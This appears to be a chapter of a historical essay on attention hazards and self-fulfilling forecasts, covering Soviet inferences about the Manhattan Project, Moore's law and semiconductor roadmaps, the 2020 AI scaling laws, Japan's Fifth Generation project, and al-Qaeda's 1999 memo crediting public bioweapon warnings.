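Bostrom warns that concealing information can show an adversary that it is worth having, and this risk applied to both sides. In April 1940 Szilard wrote to Joliot that Germany was reportedly preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret, and he gave this as a reason to reconsider publishing.

Soviet physicists drew a similar conclusion about America. In June 1940 two of Kurchatov's associates, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium very occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. The result was important, but no American responded. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for reactions. He found no papers on fission at all. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject,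 and he concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Flerov's inference was correct, and he made it without help from spies. The American physicist Herbert York later counted the lack of any response among the factors that convinced the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project. It is less clear how much effect Flerov's letter itself had. Soviet agents in Britain had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, and Stalin's government ordered work on uranium to resume only in September 1942, about five months after Flerov wrote. The agents' reports contained technical detail that no reader could have inferred from the absence of papers in the journals. Flerov's letter may have made those reports easier to believe, because he had reached the same conclusion from library research.

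## Moore's law and AI scaling laws: trend lines that became targets

From 1992 until 2016, chip industry committees published timetables for the next fifteen years of progress, which competitors anywhere could read. Most of the physicists who feared an atomic bomb, by contrast, had tried to keep their expectations from rivals. The timetables grew out of Moore's law, a 1965 forecast of how many components manufacturers would fit on a chip. People often cite it as the best example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In 2020, researchers at the American AI developer OpenAI published comparable curves, called scaling laws, which relate the computing power used to train a language model to how well the model predicts text.

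### Moore's forecast and its revisions

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. Integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon, were expensive and used mostly in military equipment. Moore wanted to convince engineers that these circuits would become the cheapest way to make electronics. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. The design with the lowest cost per component then had about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason it would not keep doubling for at least ten more years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975.

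Moore extended his trend line a decade ahead from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His forecast was still close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the decade instead of the ten he predicted.

Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, revised his forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and designs that wasted less of the chip's surface for the remaining factor of about 100. Designers had little wasted space left to eliminate, and Moore thought they could gain at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

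Moore was right about the new pace but wrong about when it would begin. Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore, explains that Moore was counting on a new type of memory chip, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth in the number of components per chip slowed almost at once, and chips ended up with fewer than he had predicted.

Mollick argues more broadly that "Moore's law" refers to several different forecasts. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only those near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and few products in those years came close. His Intel partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Later writers applied the name to memory chips, processors and processor speed.

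| Version | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 1 year | about 1,000-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | 2 years | 32-fold |
| US industry roadmap, 1994 | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| Memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, as measured by Mollick | 26 months | about 25-fold |

The last row measures components per square millimetre, so it leaves out the gain from larger chips. Even so, an industry can hardly fail to keep up with Moore's law if the law can mean anything from 32-fold to 1,000-fold growth in a decade. The law has a reputation for being self-fulfilling partly because people changed the forecast to match what happened.

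### How the industry turned the line into a schedule

Moore doubted that his 1975 forecast had any influence. He told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Mollick thinks that competition from Japan did more to set the pace. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme, with a quarter of a billion dollars from the government. When the industry moved to memory chips that stored 64 kilobits, American firms tried ambitious new techniques and ran late, while Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that the American delay would previously have postponed the whole generation of chips, but that firms now lost customers if they were late.

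Moore gave his curve some credit for Japan's success. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, he called it "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry". He said that once Japanese firms saw that each generation of memory held four times as much as the one before, they knew where the industry was going. If so, the forecast helped his competitors, as attention hazards do. But anyone could have seen the fourfold steps in the products already on sale, and he gave no example of a Japanese planner who relied on his papers.

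The evidence is much better for the 1990s, because by then the industry was writing its expectations down. It had good reason to, since a chip maker has to build a factory years before it knows what demand will be. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) puts the cost of a leading factory at $10–20 billion and the cost of one of the newest machines for printing circuit patterns at more than $400 million. The factory also needs chemicals, masks and inspection tools from other companies, all designed for circuits of the same size. A supplier may miss a whole generation of sales if its product is two years late, and nobody can use the product yet if it is two years early.

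Each company therefore does best to be ready when it expects the others to be. Many dates would work if everyone expected the same one, so the choice is arbitrary in Biggs's sense, and a published forecast can settle it.

In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel (2004), who both worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium funded jointly by chip makers and the US government, describe how American companies settled on their dates. In 1991 a government advisory committee held a workshop on whether the industry could bring the technology forward by about one generation by 2000. Participants thought it could, but companies doubted that the acceleration would be profitable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, took over the work and put Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 he chaired a meeting in Texas where about 200 people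 from companies, universities and government drew up a roadmap to 2007. It gave the size of the smallest circuit features at three-year intervals, from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007. It also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allotting 35 per cent to printing the pattern.

The roadmap also had a political purpose. Several groups had been asking Washington to fund different rescue plans for the industry, and a participant quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap* recalled that companies needed to "speak with one voice". *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps because Intel could not keep up with the predicted pace unless other companies developed the materials and machines it needed.

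The organisers of the second edition, published in 1994, assumed that complexity would continue to grow fourfold every three years, although many experts challenged this. Spencer and Seidel report that nobody could agree on how much slower progress would be, so the committee kept the old trend line. The doubters may well have been right that the pace would be difficult to sustain, but they had no alternative date for companies to plan around. Companies therefore continued to use the forecast, even though many of the people using it privately did not expect it to hold.

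In 1998 the Americans invited foreign companies to observe, and the next year the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with committees from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), about half of the 200 American participants came from chip makers and 30 per cent from their suppliers.

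Companies beat the roadmap dates. Spencer, quoted in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), said that each generation of technology had lasted three years since the 1960s, but that the industry shortened the generations after the roadmaps began. By 2001 manufacturers had reached features of about 0.13 micrometres, which the 1994 edition had scheduled for 2004. Moore had described the reason in 1997, when he told Scientific American, "In one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, he said, and each then tried to get ahead of it. A company that knows when its rivals will be ready has a reason to be ready sooner, so the announced date was not a fixed point (a date that still comes true after people have reacted to it).

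### Would chips have improved just as fast anyway?

Chips might have followed a steady curve even if nobody had been aiming at one. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. Costs tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, even though few of these industries had anything like the semiconductor roadmap. *How predictable is technological progress* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found the same general pattern in 53 technologies, with a different rate for each.

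There is a simple explanation that does not involve targets. Under Wright's law, which dates from a study of aircraft manufacture in the 1930s, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If $Q$ is everything produced so far, and $a$ and $w$ are constants for the technology, then cost is $aQ^{-w}$. Suppose production also grows exponentially, so that $Q = e^{gt}$ after $t$ years. Then

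$$\text{cost} = a\,(e^{gt})^{-w} = a\,e^{-wgt}$$

which is a steady exponential decline over time. An industry with fast-growing sales would therefore produce a Moore's-law curve without anybody having heard of one. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law predicted costs slightly better than a plain exponential trend. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), likewise found only a slight advantage, and the two methods usually made errors of similar size in the same direction. The data therefore cannot easily distinguish progress that comes from growing production from progress that simply comes with time.

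These results refute the strong claim that chips improved exponentially only because Moore predicted it. They are much weaker evidence about whether the prediction affected the rate of improvement. Chips improved far faster than most of the other technologies, and a shared timetable may have sped up progress or prevented pauses. Production also depends on expectations, since a company builds a factory because it expects customers to want the next generation. Historians can compile long cost records only for technologies that stayed in production, so the sample contains few that stalled early.

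The usual evidence that Moore's law acted as a target is the increase in research needed to keep up with it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many researchers chip companies' research spending could pay for by dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Each researcher's contribution to growth therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year, or by half every ten years. Growth would have slowed if companies had kept research constant, but they increased it by almost exactly enough to maintain the pace, as one would expect if they were working towards a target.

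But one would also expect companies in a growing market to increase their research effort. Each new generation of chips sold more than the one before, so companies could pay for more research, and competitors had to match whatever the leader spent. The paper also reports that yields of American crops such as corn and soybeans grew at a fairly steady rate while research on them increased severalfold, even though seed companies had no equivalent of Moore's law. The 18-fold increase shows that progress took a growing effort, but it can't show why companies made that effort.

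The documents from the 1990s are better evidence of influence than either set of statistics. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the roadmap to help set research priorities and that it became SEMATECH's strategic plan. After the 1992 edition concluded that companies were investing too little in design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board ordered new work on them in 1993. Both organisations changed their plans and cited the forecast, although Spencer and Seidel worked for SEMATECH and so were not independent witnesses. I know of no comparable evidence for the 1960s or 1970s. Moore's early papers most likely described progress that was happening anyway, and the later roadmaps probably made it somewhat faster and more regular by getting suppliers ready on time.

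A timetable could not sustain Moore's law indefinitely. MIT Technology Review reported that the 2015 edition of the international roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021, because smaller ones would not be worth the cost. Intel had already postponed its next generation of chips, so companies were falling behind the schedule even before the roadmap ended with that edition. Chip makers have since continued to introduce new generations, but more slowly and less regularly.

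### The 2020 scaling laws

Moore's law predicts what will happen by a certain year, while the AI scaling laws predict what a developer will get from a certain amount of computing, whenever someone pays for it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers measure its error by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

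Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes at OpenAI and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the model's size, its training data or the computing used. If a developer divides the computing sensibly between size and data, the relationship is approximately

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

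where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing used in training and $C_0$ is a constant. This is a power law, so multiplying the computing by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

| Increase in computing | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 89% |
| 100-fold | 79% |
| 1,000-fold | 71% |
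| 1,000,000-fold | 50% |

A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5 per cent. Ten times the computing would raise that to about 7 per cent. Such gains were small for the money but unusually predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could estimate the result of a large training run from a series of cheap ones. They could not tell from the curves which abilities a lower loss would bring, such as translating or writing programs.

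### GPT-3 and its imitators

In May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. It also reported that loss had stayed close to the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in computing.

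OpenAI did not need to publish the curves to be persuaded by them. Several people worked on both papers, and Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in the company in July 2019, before either appeared. People outside OpenAI saw the forecast and a striking confirmation of it at almost the same time.

Many of the first imitators said they were responding to GPT-3. Volunteers founded EleutherAI in July 2020 to build an open equivalent, and the South Korean company Naver presented its HyperCLOVA as a Korean version. Curves alone seem to have attracted little attention. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese company Baidu, had already found that error in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell along power laws as training data increased, but no comparable rush to build giant models followed.

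The scaling paper did, however, give developers specific advice about how to use more computing power. That advice was wrong, which makes it possible to look for its influence. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. For ten times the computing, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data.

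| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected the earlier advice on model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the computing, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same computing as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the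 parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on most tests. They also fitted a curve in which prediction error levels off above zero, because no model, however large, can predict the next word perfectly.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that developers had been training ever larger models partly because of the 2020 findings. The table fits this account, since developers tripled the size of their models without using more data. But high parameter counts also attracted press coverage, and a company that wanted the world's largest model would have made the same choice without reading the paper. The 2020 advice probably influenced what developers built more than whether they built anything. It may have slowed them down for two years by leading them to waste computing power. The correction spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of smaller models trained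 on much more data, and cited the DeepMind results as a motive.

### Selling the next model

The curves were especially useful for raising money, because a developer that wants ten times the budget needs evidence about a model that nobody has built. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on the scaling paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. TechCrunch reported that in fundraising documents from 2023, Anthropic proposed to build a model ten times more capable than any then available, at a cost of about $1 billion over eighteen months. In the same documents, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Both the forecast about scaling and the warning about a race gave investors a reason to invest immediately.

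Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that developers could apparently spend any amount of money and get predictable gains, and that he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop. A scaling law does not support all of this, because it predicts loss, while investors care about revenue. An 11 per cent fall in loss might be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

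The effect of the scaling forecast on investment is hard to separate from the effect of the products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years after the scaling paper, and the largest investments came after millions of people could try a language model. Investors who had ignored the curves in 2020 found them more convincing once a product was earning money. The forecast probably had its greatest effect on how much money developers asked for, while working models mostly affected whether investors provided it.

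The original trend had held up well by 2026. Sarma and colleagues call the scaling laws "remarkably consistent" within the current approach to AI, but rate their continuation as only a moderately robust signal because a change in methods could break them. They also cite an estimate that developers will run out of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Since 2024, developers have put more computing into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and into letting models reason for longer before they answer. The 2020 formula covers neither, so it now describes only part of the return on a developer's spending. Many forecasters have turned to other trend lines, such as the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete.

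If OpenAI had kept the curves private in 2020, rivals would probably have found them soon. Baidu's researchers had published similar ones in 2017, and the necessary experiments cost little compared with training GPT-3. OpenAI later reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. GPT-3 gave every well-funded laboratory a reason to suspect that such a curve existed, and any of them could have run the same kind of test. Withholding the paper while releasing the model might have delayed competitors by a year or so. They might have been delayed longer if OpenAI had also kept the model secret, but it would have had much less to show its investors.

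## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981 to 1992: a forecast that set off rival programmes

In the late 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped Japanese companies catch up with American ones in memory chips. Other governments therefore took notice when MITI announced a plan for computers. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, the ministry's advisers predicted that within about ten years Japan would have a "fifth generation" of computers able to reason and to understand speech and ordinary language. Japan had no such machine when the project ended in 1992. By then American, British and European governments and companies had committed roughly $3 billion to programmes of their own, often citing Japan as the reason.

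### What the ministry announced

Some of the forecasts were specific enough to check. The new computers were to translate between languages with 90 per cent accuracy, using a vocabulary of 100,000 words, and people would correct the rest. To build them, the ministry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982, staffed by researchers on loan from manufacturers and government laboratories.

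ICOT bet on logic programming. In most programming languages, a programmer writes the steps the computer must follow. In logic programming, she writes facts ("Ken is Yui's father", "Aiko is Ken's mother") and rules ("the mother of a parent is a grandmother"). If someone asks for Yui's grandmother, the computer works out which rules and facts give the answer. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. A computer with many processors can try many rules at once. The planners hoped to go from at most about 100,000 inferences a second to between 100 million and a billion.

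Foreign estimates of the project's cost varied widely. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) gives $500 million over the decade, while Keliher's *Policy making information technology decisional analysis*, a study of British policy, gives about £700 million, more than twice as much. The ministry eventually spent a little over 50 billion yen, or about $400 million.

People also disagreed about what the project was for. Keliher reports that the Japanese presented it as academic research for the good of mankind and invited foreign academics to join. Many in the computer industry abroad thought Japan wanted world leadership and saw the invitation as an attempt to exploit their ideas. Garvey points out that the project included no plans for commercial products. In his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term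 "artificial intelligence", described the project as a Japanese attempt to stop relying on imported science.

### How a research plan became a threat

The book McCarthy was reviewing, *The Fifth Generation*, had done much to alarm Americans. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, wrote it with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. Expert systems are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying hundreds or thousands of rules. The Japanese planners had consulted Feigenbaum, and at the Tokyo conference he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

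Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, and that Japan had to build a "knowledge industry" because it had few natural resources. They concluded that the project was a bid to become the world's dominant industrial power, and that the United States needed a large national programme in response. But Japan's need for a knowledge industry did not show that it was about to dominate one. The book's forecast also depended on the computers working as promised. In a review that October, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum observed that leading American researchers had made nearly identical claims about their own machines in 1958.

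Garvey thinks Feigenbaum turned to threats because AI researchers could no longer raise money with promises. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, funded AI generously in the 1960s and cut back in the early 1970s after disappointing results. Feigenbaum had an interest in reviving that funding. He had co-founded two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and both later won contracts from the American programme. But he may have been sincere, since others who read the Japanese plan were also alarmed.

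*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme, describes how Feigenbaum took his argument to Congress. Computer scientists mocked him as "chicken little", but he told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. The director had asked for $50 million to start a computing programme, and Battista recommended spending substantially more.

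### What DARPA's leaders thought privately

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not believe that the Japanese project was a threat. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, had suggested a big new research programme to him in the autumn of 1981, by coincidence just as MITI was announcing its own. Kahn thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress after years of tight budgets. He and Cooper visited the Japanese project and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. But they knew that Congress was worried about Japan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told historians, and he said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said that he had gone to Japan to collect material for it.

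So Cooper's stated forecast about Japan was far more alarming than his private one. The stated forecast also varied with the audience, as DARPA's successive plans show. In September 1982 Kahn justified spending $648–730 million by competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI. In his next version, in May 1983, the rival was the Soviet Union. In the executive summary and introduction of the published plan, *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), DARPA did not mention Japan and argued from military needs and recent technical advances.

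Cooper also wanted dates in the plan, because he thought Congress would not pay for open-ended research. Kahn asked specialists where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough funding, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. The result embarrassed Kahn so much that he insisted the plan list no author. One of the plan's goals was a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The designers expected the vehicle to need an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100.

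Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative in December 1983, and DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years. Roland and Shiman judge that the Japanese threat was the most effective argument for it in Congress. Feigenbaum said in 2007 that his book had "a huge influence" on the decision, and the two historians agree that it caused much of the alarm in Congress. But Kahn was already using the Japanese argument in September 1982, before the book appeared. He wanted the programme for other reasons, and President Reagan was rapidly increasing defence spending. DARPA would probably have expanded computer research anyway, but with less money or later.

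The forecast also gave American AI research a more military direction. MITI's project was civilian, but the American response included a computer to assist fighter pilots and another to help commanders manage naval battles. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new association of critics, feared that the driverless vehicle would become a robot tank and that unreliable programs would end up controlling nuclear weapons.

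American companies were quicker to respond. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the heads of computer companies after learning of the Japanese plan. Partly because of his warning, William Norris of Control Data invited eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. They founded a jointly owned research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in September 1983 and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. The Florida meeting took place before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book appeared, although Garvey presents MCC as a response to the book. The companies were responding to the Japanese announcement and to Japan's existing success in chips, so the forecast was not the only cause. In 1984 Congress helped such ventures by reducing the damages they could face under antitrust law.

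### Plans that were already in the drawer

In Britain, a pessimistic forecast had already damaged AI research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the government and predicted that its real benefits were at least 25 years away. According to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), the field was still suffering from his verdict in 1981, when leading researchers relaunched it as "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the association.

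According to Keliher's account, the Tokyo announcement was useful to people in Britain who were already seeking research funding. Two professors, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, were lobbying for a special AI programme by August 1981. In September a board of the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, proposed cutting microelectronics funding by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics company GEC, chaired the committee that stood to lose the money. He and a colleague decided to fight the cut by proposing a large national programme. The council told them that they might get more money for a national initiative, but not by simply asking for it. Then a British delegation returned from Tokyo and reported that the Japanese were very serious.

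In January 1982 the delegates joined Clarke's group for a four-day workshop, which proposed a £250 million programme with AI as its "single focus". The proposed budget gave £60 million to AI and £110 million to chips and the tools for designing them. Keliher writes that by then the struggle over the cut had become part of a national response to Japan.

The British government appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. A minister told Parliament that he had done so because Britain supported "Fifth Generation" technology, a term coined in Japan, only in a fragmentary way (Hansard, 1982). On 28 April 1983 the government approved the Alvey programme, which would cost £350 million over five years, and agreed to pay about £200 million of it. The prepared statement to the House of Lords referred only to "overseas competition", but when peers asked questions, the minister, Lord Trefgarne,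 said that Britain had to respond to the Japanese initiative (Hansard, 1983). An opposition peer welcomed the Conservative government's conversion to public funding.

The British case is the best evidence that the announcement made a difference. Officials who were planning a cut in September 1981 agreed to a large increase nineteen months later, and no technical breakthrough in between explains the change. But the researchers had chosen their subjects before anyone went to Tokyo, so the forecast mostly helped them get funding.

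Of the rival programmes, Europe's ESPRIT had the longest history of its own. Philip Treleaven, a London computer scientist who assessed the Japanese project, wrote that the European Commission set it up in response to the Tokyo conference (Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*). Keliher says that ESPRIT came first and was "in no way a response". The archives support Keliher on where the idea came from. Salén and Ballor (2026), in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, found in the papers of Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, that officials were discussing a joint technology programme by 1974. They worried about American and Japanese competition in general, but France and Germany resisted a common programme that might compete with their national ones.

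Davignon began meeting the heads of large electronics companies in February 1980. After the Tokyo conference he could warn them about new programmes abroad, and when the Commission proposed a trial phase in 1982, it cited Japan's fifth-generation computers as competition in office equipment. Japan's announcement may have helped to win over governments that had previously refused. Lobbying by the companies, which had designed the programme themselves, and the poor results of national schemes also helped. The Council of the European Communities approved the full programme in its *Council Decision on the ESPRIT Programme* (1984). The Commission had first submitted the plan in May 1982, four months before Kahn finished his first proposal for Strategic Computing, although Garvey writes that Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT.

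| Programme | Before the Tokyo conference | Start | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (American companies) | No known plan | 1983 | About $300 million over eight years |
| Strategic Computing (US) | Kahn wanted more money but had no written plan | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey (Britain) | Researchers were lobbying for an AI programme and resisting a cut | 1983 | £350 million over five years |
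| ESPRIT (European Community) | Officials had discussed a programme since 1974 | 1984 | 1.5 billion ecus (the Community's currency unit) over five years, half of it public |

In a later paper, *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey argues that the Japanese announcement "sparked a global AI arms race", and he compares it with the race people now describe between the United States and China. The dates support the weaker claim that the announcement probably led to MCC and enlarged Strategic Computing and Alvey, while ESPRIT might well have gone ahead without it. An American paper written soon after Strategic Computing began (published by the Nautilus Institute, 2012) suggested that Japan "may have done a great service" by drawing the world's attention to the need for faster computers.

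### What the programmes delivered

By 1992 ICOT had built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. The largest exceeded 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the target. But the machines could not hold a conversation or translate as the planners had predicted. Few customers wanted them, and the ministry gave the software away. Manufacturers had improved ordinary microprocessors so quickly that specialised computers were losing their advantage.

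Strategic Computing fell short in a similar way. Roland and Shiman conclude that it produced some remarkable technology but never the promised machine intelligence, and DARPA turned to "high performance computing" instead. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, had warned in a 1984 Defense Science Board report that the programme might waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe. He recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's book, also suggests that many of the goals were premature. If so, a forecast could raise a great deal of money without bringing thinking machines much closer.

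Alvey and ESPRIT did more for the organisation of research than for AI. Treleaven, who was sympathetic to the Japanese project, thought the change in organisation was the project's main effect outside Japan. He recalled that European companies and universities had little contact before the Tokyo conference, even within one country, and that joint research afterwards became the normal way to spend public research money. But joint research did not save Britain's computer industry. In 1990, as Alvey ended, Japan's Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

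### The fall in AI funding

Funders lost interest in AI well before the Japanese project ended. Companies that had bought expert systems found that they were expensive to maintain and often failed on unfamiliar cases, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that November, doubted that AI was ready and sharply cut funding for it. The British government steadily reduced Alvey's funding from 1988, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*.

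These cuts also had other causes. A 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit had already disrupted Strategic Computing. Not every funder cut back. The second phase of ESPRIT, from 1987 to 1992, still included basic research in AI, according to its CORDIS entry, *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)*. But disappointment caused much of the decline in the United States, where researchers and companies had promised the most. The same pattern had preceded the cuts of the early 1970s, according to the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Researchers who missed their targets felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more".

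Garvey observes that American computer scientists later called the Japanese project a failure, and that many claimed they had never taken the threat seriously. They rarely judged their own programmes by the same standard. At a 1985 conference on Strategic Computing, one participant already called that programme a success because "We've got the money".

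## Warnings about biological weapons and mirror bacteria

Historians can rarely check whether a public warning gave terrorists an idea, because terrorists seldom leave records like the budgets, minutes and speeches left by the governments and companies that responded to Japan's computer project. One exception is a record found by accident on a second-hand computer in Kabul in late 2001.

### The Kabul memo

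Alan Cullison, who was covering the war in Afghanistan for the Wall Street Journal, bought two used computers for $1,100 after his laptop was smashed. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising Cullison's account in The Atlantic that year, reports that thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before Kabul fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of the desktop machine.

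One file was a message dated 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", by saying again and again how worried it was that people could make them "simply with easily available materials".

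This is the most direct known evidence of an attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri learned where to look from the warnings, though they revealed no secret, since the weapons were old and the literature was in libraries. Bostrom's search argument is that a public debate helps an attacker in this way. Al-Zawahiri was also writing privately to a colleague, before either man knew how the project would turn out, and had no reason to mislead the people who had issued the warnings.

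He did not name them, but Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of the scene was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Cohen had reasons to warn the public. A month later he announced that the United States would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax, and people might have objected more if they had never heard of the danger.

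It is harder to show that al-Qaeda would have ignored biological weapons if Cohen and others had kept quiet. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo, and according to the Combating Terrorism Center article, al-Qaeda already had a committee for them in the early 1990s. Harmouch (2026) likewise attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition. So al-Qaeda was already looking for a weapon of mass destruction, and the warnings at most helped it choose one. Al-Zawahiri may also have exaggerated how much the warnings had influenced him, because he was trying to interest Atef in a project, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for acquiring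 it.

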